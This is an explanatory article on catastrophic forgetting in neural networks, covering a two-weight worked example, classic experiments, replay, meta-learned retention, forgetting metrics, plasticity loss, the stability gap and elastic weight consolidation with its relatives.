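# Training neural networks not to forget: retention as a learned objective and hand-designed fixes

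## Why neural networks forget, and two ways to respond

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of performance on earlier tasks caused by training a neural network on later ones. A network that has learned to tell pianos from guitars, and then trains only on saxophones and violins, will often soon fail on pianos and guitars. Forgetting is also expensive. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi note in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) that companies with new data tend to retrain the whole network from scratch on old and new data together, because a quick update on the new data alone does not work.

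Continual learning means learning from data whose tasks or distribution change over time, without free access to all earlier data. Its two basic quantities are retention, how much performance on earlier tasks survives later training, and plasticity, the network's ability to keep learning new tasks. Most remedies for forgetting are rules researchers write by hand. A smaller line of work instead trains the learner itself to keep doing well on old tasks after learning new ones.

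### A network with two weights

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. It combines an input, such as the pixels of an image, with its weights to produce an output, such as a guess at what the image shows. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the outputs are on a set of examples. Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates for each weight how a slight change would affect the loss, moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

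The loss measures performance only on the current training examples. If they all come from task B, the loss doesn't depend on how well the network does task A, so training changes the weights that produced good answers to A in whatever way reduces the loss on B.

A model with two weights is enough to show this. Its prediction is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs, and its loss is half the squared error. The target output is 2 for the input (1, 1) in task A and 0 for the input (1, 0) in task B. Both weights start at zero.

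On task A both inputs are 1, so every step raises the two weights by the same amount until they reach (1, 1), where the answer is exactly 2. On task B the second input is zero. The loss is ½w₁², which does not involve w₂, so training shrinks w₁ to 0 and leaves w₂ at 1. This corrects the answer on B but lowers the answer on A from 2 to 1. With a step size of 0.1, A's answer falls to 1.9 after one step on B and to about 1.35 after ten. Researchers call it interference when an update lowers the loss on one example or task and raises it on another.

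| Stage | Weights (w₁, w₂) | Answer to A (target 2) | Answer to B (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| After training on A | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| After then training on B | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| After training on A and B together | (0, 2) | 2 | 0 |

The last row matters most. Every pair of weights that adds up to 2 solves A, and every pair with w₁ = 0 solves B. On a graph these are two lines that cross at (0, 2). Training on B alone moved the weights by the shortest route from (1, 1) to B's line, which took them off A's line. A diagonal route, with w₂ rising as fast as w₁ fell, would have kept A solved throughout, but B's example contains no information that would direct gradient descent along it.

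Large networks forget in much the same way. In *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, a review of the first decade of research, French (1999) describes learning as movement between points in the space of all possible weights. Forgetting is catastrophic when the point that suits the new patterns is useless for the old ones. He adds that this space has "weight cliffs", where even a short move ruins earlier learning, so the damage can be far more abrupt than in the two-weight case.

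### The first demonstrations

Researchers expected some forgetting from early on. According to van de Ven and colleagues, Hinton and colleagues supposed in 1986 that a new task would require many small weight changes, whose effects on old tasks would mostly cancel out. Psychologists who tested networks as models of human memory soon found that these effects did not mostly cancel out.

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a network with 50 hidden units to add. Its input coded two digits and an operation sign, and its output coded the answer. Each digit activated three neighbouring input units out of twelve, so 3 and 4 shared two active units. Using digits from 1 to 9, the network first practised the 17 sums that contain a 1 until it got them all right, then trained on the 17 that contain a 2. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist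 Networks?*, report that accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 57% after one pass through the twos and to 30% after two. French reports that it fell to 1% after about ten passes and to zero by fifteen. When McCloskey and Cohen mixed the addition problems together instead of teaching them in blocks, the same network learned them all.

They also tested the network with an experiment that Barnes and Underwood had run on people in 1959. Volunteers learned pairs of a nonsense syllable and an adjective, such as "dax" and "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. The volunteers forgot the first list gradually and could still recall more than half of it once they had mastered the second. The network lost almost the whole first list before it got anything on the second list right. The word "catastrophic" comes from this comparison with people.

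Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, gave networks a standard memory test in which they studied items one at a time and later had to distinguish them from unstudied items. The networks rapidly forgot items they had learned well as they learned new ones. Their ability to distinguish studied from unstudied items also fell or fluctuated as learning continued, whereas in people it improves.

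Hetherington and Seidenberg accepted the arithmetic result but disputed how much it proved. Their copy of the network, trained on sets of 16 problems with no overlap, at first answered all 16 ones problems correctly. That fell to an average of 8.6 after one pass through the twos and 2.8 after five. But the weights still held some trace of the ones. After 40 passes through the twos, the network got 12.5% of the ones right, and three passes of renewed practice raised that to 86%. It also relearned the ones faster than it learned the threes, an equally hard set it had never been trained on.

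They then tried a schedule closer to a school textbook's, introducing each new set of problems while gradually phasing out earlier sets. The network still answered 91% of the ones problems correctly 35 passes after it last practiced them, and after 2,730 trials on other problems.

This narrows the 1989 finding considerably but doesn't overturn it. The gentler schedule works because the old problems stay available for some time after the new ones arrive, so a learner that has lost its old data cannot use it. The two-weight network behaves similarly if it can return to A. From (0, 1), a second round on A moves the weights to (0.5, 1.5), and a second round on B moves them to (0, 1.5). After each round on B, the network's answer for A is higher, rising from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 and on towards 2. Alternating between A and B therefore finds the shared solution that a single pass in order misses.

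### Room for both tasks

A network can forget even when it has enough capacity for both tasks. In the two-weight example, the solution (0, 2) was available throughout. Hetherington and Seidenberg tried 13, 25 and 50 hidden units and got essentially similar results each time. More generally, networks that forget when trained on two tasks in sequence can typically do both when trained on them jointly. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2023), in *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms*, conclude from this that capacity is "not the fundamental cause". They attribute forgetting to the learning algorithm, which fits the current task without accounting for the effect on other tasks.

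A network can still run out of capacity. Suppose a third task requires the two-weight network to output 5 on the input (0, 1). No pair of weights satisfies all three tasks, so no training method can avoid error on at least one of them. If joint training succeeds where sequential training fails, lack of capacity was not the cause.

Forgetting is also easy to prevent if nothing else matters. Freezing both weights at (1, 1) after task A gives perfect retention, but B's answer stays wrong. Giving each task its own weights also works, but then nothing learned on one task can help with another. According to French, the single set of shared weights that lets neural networks generalise to new inputs also exposes old knowledge to every new update. The difficulty of learning new things without losing old knowledge is called the stability–plasticity problem.

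### Replay, and three ways to set the test

The most widely used remedy is replay, which mixes stored or generated examples of earlier tasks into later training. A network that is learning saxophones, for instance, would see a few stored pictures of pianos in every batch. Formally,

total loss = loss on the new data + loss on the replayed data.

In the two-weight case, adding A's single example back in while training on B moves the weights from (1, 1) to (0, 2) without any forgetting. Replay imitates joint training and has some of the same drawbacks, because the learner must store or generate old data and keep computing on it. But Van de Ven and colleagues report that a relatively small amount of replay can be enough, since learning something usually takes more effort than keeping it. They think replay plays an important and perhaps necessary role in large and complex problems.

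How hard it is to avoid forgetting depends heavily on what the network must do at test time. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three settings. Split MNIST, a common toy benchmark, illustrates all three. It divides handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each (0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on).

- In task-incremental learning the test names the task. The network sees a digit, along with the information that it comes from the first pair, and has only to choose between 0 and 1. Learning the piano and then the violin is an everyday case, since a player always knows which instrument is in hand.
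- In domain-incremental learning the test does not name the task, but all tasks share the same outputs. The network must answer "even" or "odd" for a digit from any pair. Learning to drive in sunshine and later in snow is like this.
- In class-incremental learning the network must also tell apart classes that belong to different tasks. It has to choose among all ten digits, although it never saw a 0 and a 7 in the same task. A child who learns cats and dogs first, and cows and horses later, must still be able to tell a cat from a cow.

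A forgetting score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the setting. In task-incremental learning, using a separate network for each task prevents forgetting entirely, so the challenge is to share what the tasks have in common. Class-incremental learning is much harder, especially when the method can't store old examples. The two-weight network is domain-incremental because it has one output for both tasks and receives no label identifying each input's task.

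### A loop around the learning

The other response to forgetting relies on meta-learning, or learning to learn. Ordinary training adjusts the weights but keeps the learning procedure fixed, including the starting weights, the step size and the update rule. Meta-learning adjusts the procedure as well. *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues, 2020) describes it as two nested processes. The inner loop is ordinary learning, such as training on A and then on B. The outer loop changes part of the learning procedure to improve the inner loop's results. For example, it can run the inner loop from many starting points and shift the starting weights towards those that give better results.

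Let ω be whatever the outer loop may change, and let θ(ω) be the weights the inner loop reaches when it runs under ω. The outer loop searches for the ω that minimises the sum of L(θ(ω)) over many runs of the inner loop, where L, the outer objective, measures the loss after each run. L trains for retention only if it includes the loss on A after the network has learned B.

Let ω be the starting point of the two-weight network. Training on A and then on B from (0, 0) ended at (0, 1). From (−1, 1), the same gradient descent on A leads to (0, 2), where the error on B is already zero. Training on B then leaves the weights unchanged, so the network forgets nothing about A, without a new update rule, stored examples or a penalty.

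That starting point suits this pair of tasks and perhaps no other. If the second task asks for 0 on the input (0, 1) instead, the start at (−1, 1) does worse than the plain start at zero, leaving A's answer at 0 instead of 1. For this reason researchers separate meta-training, in which the outer loop runs, from meta-testing, in which the finished learner is given new tasks and the outer loop makes no further changes. Irie and colleagues, for instance, meta-train on image collections such as Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, and meta-test on others, including the MNIST digits. Hospedales and colleagues use the term meta-overfitting for cases where what the outer loop has learned fails to carry over to new tasks, and they describe it as relatively common when there are few meta-training tasks.

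### Who decides what to protect

For as long as researchers have studied forgetting in neural networks, they have designed protections based on their theories of why it happens. Kortge (1990), in *Episodic Memory in Connectionist Networks*, responded to the criticism that such networks seemed unable to remember individual episodes. He blamed the update rule and wrote a new one, which made larger changes where the network had failed to reproduce its input and smaller ones where the input was already familiar. French's method strengthened the most active hidden units for each pattern and weakened the rest, so that different patterns would share fewer units. The best-known modern design is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which estimates how much each weight matters to earlier tasks and penalises changes to the important ones.

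The alternative is to run the inner loop, measure how well the network still performs the old tasks, and use the outer loop to improve that result. Irie and colleagues put good performance on both old and new tasks directly into the outer objective, so that the network learns how to achieve it through training. Few methods did this when Hospedales and colleagues wrote their survey in 2020, as most work on continual learning pursued the goal without explicitly optimising it.

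The contrast is easy to overstate, because a penalty is also a term in a loss, and gradient descent minimises it like any other. A typical penalty gives

total loss = loss on the new data + ½ × the sum, over all weights, of importance × (change since the old task)².

The hand-designed penalty measures how far the weights have moved, which is a sometimes inaccurate proxy for the harm done to the old task. In the two-weight example, the squared distance from (1, 1) is 1 at (0, 1), where A's answer is wrong, and 2 at (0, 2), where it is right. If both weights are given equal importance, the penalty favours the solution that forgets A. An outer objective that measures A's loss after training on B ranks the two points correctly.

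Replay falls between the two responses. It measures the loss on old examples, but it uses that loss to adjust the network's weights during training, and a person still decides which examples to keep and how heavily to count them. A researcher can also combine the two responses by choosing the form of a penalty and having an outer loop learn its strength from measured results.

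## Measuring forgetting and telling it from other failures

Training a network for retention and comparing methods both require a measure of retention. Most papers use metrics that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato proposed in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017), all calculated from a table of test scores called the accuracy matrix.

### The accuracy matrix

Researchers fill in the matrix by testing the network on every task, including those it has not trained on yet, each time it finishes training on one. R(i, j) is the accuracy on task j after training on task i. In this invented example, each of the three tasks is a choice between two classes, so an untrained network scores 50%.

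| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 90 | 55 | 50 |
| After training on task 2 | 75 | 90 | 60 |
| After training on task 3 | 60 | 75 | 90 |

The diagonal holds each task's score right after the network learned it. Going down a column from there shows how much of that score survives. With T tasks, and b(j) for the untrained network's accuracy on task j, the three standard measures are:

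- Average final accuracy is the mean of the last row, (1/T) × Σ R(T, j). Here it is (60 + 75 + 90)/3 = 75.
- Backward transfer is the mean of R(T, j) − R(j, j) over every task except the last. Here it is (−30 − 15)/2 = −22.5 points. Some papers flip the sign and call the result average forgetting.
- Forward transfer is the mean of R(j−1, j) − b(j) over every task except the first. It compares the score just before training on a task with an untrained network's score. Here it is (5 + 10)/2 = 7.5 points.

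Now take a steadier learner that reaches only 75% on each task but never loses any of it. Its last row is 75, 75, 75, so its average final accuracy is also 75, but its backward transfer is zero. The two learners tie because the measures are linked:

average final accuracy = average accuracy right after learning + (T − 1)/T × backward transfer.

For the quick learner this gives 90 − ⅔ × 22.5 = 75, and for the steady one 75 + 0 = 75.

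Something similar happened when Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained networks on 20 tasks in a row, each showing the MNIST digits rotated by a different angle, with one pass through the data. EWC finished at 55% average accuracy with a backward transfer of −19 points. Twenty separate networks, one per task, finished at 56% with no forgetting. By the formula above, EWC must have averaged about 73% right after learning each task, so it learned fairly well and then forgot. The separate networks, each with a twentieth of the hidden units, learned poorly but did not forget.

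### What each measure rewards

A third learner could train on task 1 and then freeze its weights. Every row of its matrix would read 90, 55, 50.

| Learner | Average right after learning | Average final accuracy | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 90 | 75 | −22.5 |
| Steady | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| Frozen after task 1 | 65 | 65 | 0 |

If learners are ranked by backward transfer alone, the frozen learner ties for first place, as would a network that never trained. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato therefore use the transfer scores only to choose between models with similar average accuracy. Even that rule involves a judgement, because it ranks the steady learner above the quick one, and someone who mostly needs the newest task done well would choose the quick one.

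The problem gets worse when the measure becomes an outer objective, because the outer loop will exploit whatever the measure leaves out. If only old tasks count and the outer loop can adjust the step size, it can score well by setting the step size to zero, so that the network forgets nothing but also learns nothing new. The objective therefore has to include the new task, and some studies of language models likewise score new-task gain and retention jointly.

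Papers use the name "forward transfer" for different things. *Restricted Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Continual Learning* (2023) mainly uses it for accuracy on new tasks after training on them, and reports the version defined above separately. The quick learner scores 90 on the first version and 7.5 on the second. *Fine-Grained Gradient Restriction* (2024) avoids some of the confusion by calling the average of the diagonal "average learning accuracy". This number should be reported with any forgetting score, because it shows how much the network had learned and could therefore forget.

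### Too little capacity, or too little plasticity

If a network can learn all the tasks when trained on them together, a lack of capacity does not explain why it fails when trained on them in sequence. On the rotated digits, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's network reached 83% accuracy after one pass through all 20 tasks shuffled together and 89% after five. Trained on the tasks in sequence, it reached 53% with one pass per task but only 43% with five, because the extra training on each task made it forget more of the others.

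Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn new tasks. It lowers scores along the diagonal of the accuracy matrix, whereas forgetting lowers scores down a column. The main demonstration is by Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). They trained a network to tell apart one pair of classes after another, such as cats and houses, then stop signs and school buses. The pairs came from the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They scored each pair only once, right after training on it, so forgetting could not affect the result. The tasks did not get harder over time, yet accuracy fell from as high as 88% on early pairs to about that of a linear network (one with no hidden layers) or lower by the 2,000th.

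Their other image experiment used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The network started with five classes and received five more at a time, while continuing to train on all the old ones. At first it did better than a network retrained from scratch on the same classes, but after 40 classes it began to fall behind, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower. The number of units that were almost never active had also grown rapidly. Resetting a tiny fraction of little-used units at every step helped, a method the researchers call continual backpropagation. In the ImageNet experiment, a penalty that pulls all weights towards zero also worked. Neither experiment measured retention, because the network either kept training on the old data or was never tested on it again.

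It is less clear how serious plasticity loss is outside such benchmarks. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, point out that the usual tests switch tasks abruptly. In one test, the network has to memorise a new set of random labels for the MNIST images in each task. An ordinary network's training accuracy fell from 100% to chance after 50 tasks. They then added intermediate stages, in which the old labels gradually gave way to an even mixture of all labels, and that mixture to the new labels. Networks kept more plasticity when the change was more gradual. With abrupt switches, accuracy fell sharply after about 20 tasks, but with steps of 2% it stayed nearly perfect throughout that comparison.

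They argue that a small change in the task moves the nearest good solution only slightly, so gradient descent can follow it, whereas a sudden change can leave the weights stuck at a poor one. They prove a version of this for an idealised loss that changes smoothly from one stage to the next. But random labels are an extreme case. When they shuffled the images' pixels instead and kept the labels, an untreated network lost only around 10% in test accuracy over 100 tasks. Continual ImageNet also switches tasks abruptly, so the switching may cause some of its decline, but the random-label results can't show how much because memorising random labels is too different a task.

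Plasticity loss can make a forgetting score look better. If a network barely learns its later tasks, its accuracy on them can't fall much, which pushes backward transfer towards zero.

### The stability gap

The accuracy matrix has one row per task, so it misses anything that happens during training on a task. With replay, for example, the two-weight network eventually solves both tasks, but at a step size of 0.1, A's answer first falls from 2 to 1.71 after eight steps on the mixture of A and B. It recovers to 1.94 after fifty steps, so a test at the end would show almost no forgetting.

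De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, found the same pattern in real networks by testing them after every update. They call the temporary drop the stability gap. In one experiment, a network with replay learned 100 classes of photographs in 20 tasks and had to choose among all the classes it had seen. Its average final accuracy was 32.9%, but the lowest accuracy it reached on each earlier task after learning it averaged 0.5%. When they tested only once every 1,000 updates, this average low rose to 3.6% because the tests missed the deepest drops.

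The gap grows when consecutive tasks differ more. On three tasks of rotated digits, increasing the rotation between tasks from 10° to 80° lowered average final accuracy by only 6.6 points, but average minimum accuracy fell from 94.3% to 69.2%.

The two-weight network shows why this happens. When training on B begins, the error on A is zero, so A's replayed example has no effect on the first step. The example produces a corrective gradient only after the network's answer on A has got worse. De Lange and colleagues conclude that replay preserves old knowledge at least partly by letting the network lose it and relearn it.

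Importance penalties have the same weakness, since a penalty on moving the weights is zero until they move. The researchers also found a stability gap with EWC. They thought Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's gradient episodic memory might avoid the gap, because it stores old examples and alters any update whose direction would raise the loss on them, however small their gradients are. On Split MNIST, its gap was larger than plain replay's, and they could not fully explain why.

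A short drop in performance may not matter if nobody uses the network until training is over, but it matters a good deal for a system that keeps learning while in use. An outer objective that measures the loss only at the end of the inner loop doesn't penalize such a drop. People may have a stability gap as well. For instance, a student's French might get worse for a while when they start Spanish, even if they keep up their French lessons. Researchers in Groningen and Leuven have begun to study this, according to Rijksuniversiteit Groningen's *Vergeetachtig neuraal netwerk laat zien hoe mensen leren* (2026).

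### Old tasks that come back after a few examples

After three passes of practice, Hetherington and Seidenberg's arithmetic network regained most of the sums it had forgotten. Inamdar, Milenia and colleagues (2026), in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation*, turned that kind of relearning into a standard test. They trained networks on five sequences of 5 to 20 image tasks, using six methods that included plain sequential training, EWC and several forms of replay. After every task they saved a copy of the network and tested it on all tasks, past and future. Before each test, the copy got 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 training examples from the task being tested and took ten gradient steps on them. A sequence of 20 tasks needs 20 × 20 × 5 = 2,000 tests.

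With no examples, replay did well on old tasks, as usual, and plain sequential training was often close to guessing. With five examples, plain training recovered most of its lost accuracy and came close to the replay methods. Accuracy rose much more on old tasks than on tasks the networks had never seen, so much of the old knowledge must still have been there, and the networks were not just learning these small tasks from scratch.

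The researchers suggest that a few examples at test time could sometimes replace replay during training. This only works if someone knows in advance which old task the network will face and has labelled examples of it. A network that must perform the task without those examples has still forgotten it, even if its weights retain some of what it learned.

The same test separated methods that had looked equally plastic because their accuracy right after full training on a task was nearly identical. Given only ten examples of a future task, networks trained with EWC did worse and worse as the longer task sequences went on.

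Inamdar and colleagues also propose a measure of how fast a network adapts, which they call per-shot plasticity. They plot the network's error against the number of examples, rescale the curve so that the worst error is 1 and the best is 0, and take its average height, so a lower score means faster adaptation. A network that makes all its improvement on the first of ten examples scores 0.05, and one that improves evenly scores 0.5. Because of the rescaling, the score doesn't reflect the size of the improvement. A network whose error falls by only one point on the first example and not at all afterwards also scores 0.05.

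To make networks adapt faster, the researchers added what they call foresight meta-learning. Before each new task, the learner gets five examples per class from each of the next three tasks (only the next one in the shortest sequence). The inner loop takes a few training steps on these examples, starting from the current weights θ. The outer loop measures the loss on other examples from the same tasks and shifts θ to reduce it:

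new θ = θ − β × gradient of Σ (loss on task i after a few steps on task i),

where β is the outer loop's step size and the sum runs over the upcoming tasks. Normal training on the next task then starts from the new θ.

For most methods, foresight raised five-example accuracy on tasks further ahead than those the learner had previewed. In some cases it also improved old tasks, although the outer objective doesn't include them. The exception was a version of CIFAR-100 in which each task was a separate family of related classes, so the tasks had little in common. Foresight lowered five-example accuracy on that sequence but improved per-shot plasticity, so whether the method helped there depends on the measure. The method also needs data from future tasks, which a continual learner usually doesn't have.

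### Fast and slow forgetting in language models

Language models can also stop doing something long before they lose the knowledge behind it. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, using an artificial grammar so that they could track every rule. Symbols in the grammar expand into pairs of lower-level symbols over four levels, and each symbol has six interchangeable expansions. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on the full grammar, then continued training it on text that used only three of the six expansions.

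At first, half of the expansions the model generated were ones omitted from the new text. That share soon fell to nearly zero. But when an omitted expansion appeared in the input, the model's internal activity remained almost the same as for a permitted expansion with the same meaning, and the model still predicted the next symbol well. This ability lasted for orders of magnitude more training steps before it also decayed.

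Tripling the step size made the output change about three times sooner and the loss of internal knowledge occur about nine times sooner. These ratios fit two different causes. Training steadily pushes the output to change, and a steady push moves a weight a distance proportional to step size × number of steps. The internal knowledge erodes through random variation between batches, which mostly cancels out, so the distance grows only with step size × the square root of the number of steps.

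The researchers repeated the experiment with real text. They trained a model with 34 million weights on passages that mixed English and French sentences, then on English alone. Well before step 100, the model had stopped writing French. When they brought the mixed text back at step 100, its French recovered almost immediately. When they brought it back at step 1,000 or later, relearning took almost as long as for a model that had seen only English. English and Turkish gave a similar pattern. In larger models for writing code, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, they found this gap between when a model stops showing a skill and when it can no longer relearn it quickly only "in limited cases", so the gap may not be general.

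Relearning speed is also an imperfect test of what a network has retained. In the grammar experiment, relearning began to slow while the internal knowledge was still intact. Longer training on restricted text made the model less likely to produce the deleted rules, and reversing that took extra training steps.

Luo and colleagues also tried pulling the weights towards zero during training, much like the method that preserved plasticity for Dohare and colleagues. When the pull was strong enough, the internal knowledge disappeared sooner. A strong enough pull towards the original weights preserved that knowledge for the whole run, but the model still stopped using the deleted rules just as quickly.

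## Hand-designed penalties: elastic weight consolidation and its relatives

The simplest way to protect an old task is to pull every weight towards its old value with equal force. But this restrains weights the old task barely uses as firmly as those it depends on, which makes the new task harder to learn than necessary. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) pulls harder on the weights that matter more to the old task. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, compare the method to tying the weights to their old values with springs of varying stiffness.

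### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

The derivation treats training as a search for probable weights. For the usual losses, the loss on a dataset is −log p(data | θ), where θ is the set of all the network's weights and p(data | θ) is the probability the network gives to the correct outputs. Bayes' rule combines this probability with a prior, which describes how plausible each θ was before the data arrived, to give a posterior, which describes how plausible each θ is afterwards.

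If task A comes first and task B second, the posterior after A serves as the prior for B:

log p(θ | A and B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) + constant.

Here log p(B | θ) is minus the loss on B, and log p(θ | A) contains all the information about the weights that A's data can provide. A learner that stored the posterior p(θ | A) exactly could discard A's data without forgetting A. But the posterior assigns a value to every possible combination of weights, which is too much to store for a large network, so EWC approximates it.

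Training on A ends at weights θ_A, where log p(θ | A) peaks. A smooth curve is roughly a parabola near its peak, so EWC replaces log p(θ | A) with a parabola that has the same peak and the same curvature at that peak. This step, called the Laplace approximation, makes the posterior a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on θ_A.

The curvature comes from the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the network's predicted probabilities react to small changes in the weights. The full Fisher information is a matrix with one entry for every pair of weights, so a network with a million weights would need a trillion entries. EWC keeps only the million entries on the diagonal, one per weight, and sets the rest to zero. The entry for weight i is

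F_i = average of (∂ log p(y | x, θ) / ∂θ_i)² at θ = θ_A,

where the average runs over A's inputs x and over outputs y sampled from the network's own predictions. The loss that EWC minimises during training on B is then

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) × Σ F_i × (θ_i − θ_A,i)².

L_B is the loss on B, θ_i is the current value of weight i, and θ_A,i is its value at the end of training on A. The sum runs over all weights, and λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. Huszár (2017) points out in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* that λ replaces the number of examples in A, which is the factor the derivation gives. Researchers usually try several values of λ and keep the best, though an outer loop can also learn it.

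### What the diagonal leaves out

In the two-weight network, training on A ended at (1, 1). We can turn the network's predictions into probabilities by treating each one as the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, so that −log p is half the squared error plus a constant. The Fisher entry for a pair of weights is then the product of their inputs. A's only input is (1, 1), so all four entries of the Fisher matrix are 1.

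The diagonal gives each weight an importance of 1. With λ = 1, the loss during training on B is

½w₁² + ½(w₁ − 1)² + ½(w₂ − 1)²,

which is lowest at (0.5, 1). The network now answers 1.5 on A instead of 2, and 0.5 on B instead of 0. It is half wrong on both tasks, in the sense that each error is half of what it would be if training had served only the other task.

With the full matrix, the penalty is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)², which is exactly A's loss. Training then ends at (0, 2), where both answers are right.

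| Penalty during training on B | Final weights | Answer to A (target 2) | Answer to B (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Diagonal, λ = 1 | (0.5, 1) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Diagonal, λ = 9 | (0.9, 1) | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Full matrix, any λ above 0 | (0, 2) | 2 | 0 |

A stronger diagonal penalty only shifts error from A to B, and the two errors add up to 1 at every strength. Lowering w₁ does not harm A if w₂ rises by the same amount, but only the off-diagonal entries capture this. Without them, the penalty discourages any rise in w₂, so w₂ stays at 1. The diagonal approximation is the only cause of the problem in this example, because A's loss is quadratic and the Gaussian approximation is therefore exact. In a real network, the Gaussian approximation adds its own error, which grows as the weights move away from θ_A.

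Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested their importance estimates by training a network on one Atari game and then adding random noise to its weights. Noise aimed mostly at low-importance weights lowered the score less than noise spread evenly, so the estimates carry useful information. But noise confined to weights that were estimated to have no effect lowered the score as much as noise aimed at low-importance weights. They concluded that EWC underestimates the importance of some weights, and that this is probably its main limitation.

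Later methods restore some of the missing entries. *Online Structured Laplace Approximations for Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* uses a compact approximation of the curvature that includes interactions between weights in the same layer, and reports over 90% accuracy across 50 versions of MNIST with shuffled pixels. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) applies a rank-1 Fisher, a matrix built from a single direction in weight space, to networks that generate images. A rank-1 matrix would be exact for task A of the two-weight network, since A has only one example and so one direction that matters.

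### Other ways to decide what to protect

Synaptic intelligence, which Zenke, Poole and Ganguli proposed in 2017, measures importance while the network is learning A instead of afterwards. At each step it multiplies a weight's change by the slope of the loss, which gives that weight's share of the fall in loss. It adds these shares to a running total for each weight and, when training on A ends, divides the total by the square of the distance the weight moved. In the two-weight network, the loss on A falls from 2 to 0. Each weight accounts for half of the fall and moves a distance of 1, so both get an importance of 1, just as in EWC. The method needs no extra pass through A's data, but a weight that already had the right value before training on A gets no importance, however much A depends on it.

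Memory aware synapses, from Aljundi and colleagues (2018), scores each weight by how sensitive the network's output is to it, without using the loss. It measures how fast the squared length of the output vector changes as the weight changes, and averages the result over many inputs. This requires no correct answers, so unlabelled data will do. On A's input, the two-weight network outputs 2, and the square of that output rises at a rate of 4 with each weight, so both weights get an importance of 4. In the penalty above with λ = 1, that leads to (0.8, 1), a stiffer version of the same compromise. All three measures score weights one at a time, so none can represent the harmless exchange between w₁ and w₂.

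Learning without forgetting, which Li and Hoiem published in 2016, protects the network's outputs instead of its weights. It saves a copy of the network before training on the new task and runs the new task's inputs through that copy. The network then trains to match both the new labels and the copy's outputs. For a classifier, these outputs are probabilities for all the old classes, known as soft targets. The method stores no old data, but it preserves old behaviour only on the new task's inputs. In the two-weight case, the copy outputs 1 for B's input, while the label is 0. If both targets count equally, training ends at (0.5, 1), the same weights as EWC. The second input is always zero in B, so the copy's outputs contain no information about w₂.

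### Shuffled digits and Atari games

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on permuted MNIST, in which every task uses the same handwritten digits but shuffles their pixels in a different fixed order. Each task is as hard as the original but needs a different solution. With plain training, the network soon forgot the first task. An equal pull on all weights preserved much of its performance on that task but kept it from learning the second one well. With EWC, the network learned the second task well and retained the first. Earlier attempts had worked reasonably well on at most two shuffles, whereas EWC handled a longer sequence with only a modest rise in errors.

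The EWC paper also compared which weights different tasks relied on. When two tasks differed in only a few pixels, the same weights were important throughout the network. When almost the whole image differed, the tasks used largely separate weights in the early layers and shared those nearer the output. Permuted MNIST was therefore a favourable test for EWC, because a network can process very different inputs with separate early weights and still share the later ones.

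In the more ambitious Atari experiment, one network played ten games in turn, returning to each several times. Each game contributed at most 1 point, for human-level play, so the maximum total was 10. With plain training the total stayed below 1, and the network never learned to play more than one game at a time. With EWC it learned several, though it did not match ten separate networks. Besides the penalty, the EWC network had a short-term store of recent experience for each game, some weights specific to each game, and a separate model to recognise which game was being played. Giving the network the correct game label instead improved the score only modestly.

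Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the digit result in a paper also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They found that EWC greatly reduced forgetting on both shuffled and rotated digits, but made the network slightly worse at learning new tasks.

### Where weight penalties fail

Research groups had reported both excellent and terrible results for EWC. In *Three scenarios for continual learning*, Van de Ven and Tolias (2019) traced much of the disagreement to the test setting. They ran the main methods on Split MNIST in all three settings, using the same type of network, searching for the best penalty strength, and running each method 20 times.

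When task identity was provided at test time, EWC averaged 98.6% accuracy over the five tasks, compared with 87.2% for plain sequential training and 99.7% for joint training, closing about 92% of the gap between them. In the domain-incremental setting, where task identity was not provided, EWC reached 64.0%, compared with 59.2% for plain training and 98.4% for joint training, closing about 12% of the gap. Synaptic intelligence scored 99.1% with task identity but also performed poorly without it.

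In the class-incremental setting, with ten digits to choose from, plain training scored 19.9% and joint training 97.9%. A network that recognises only the last two digits it learned would score about 20%. Van de Ven and Tolias report that the weight penalties failed completely in this setting. *A Methodology-Oriented Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Incremental Deep Neural Networks* (2024) reports 20.6% for the EWC family and 21.5% for learning without forgetting in a similar comparison. Only methods with replay did well in the harder settings, scoring above 90%.

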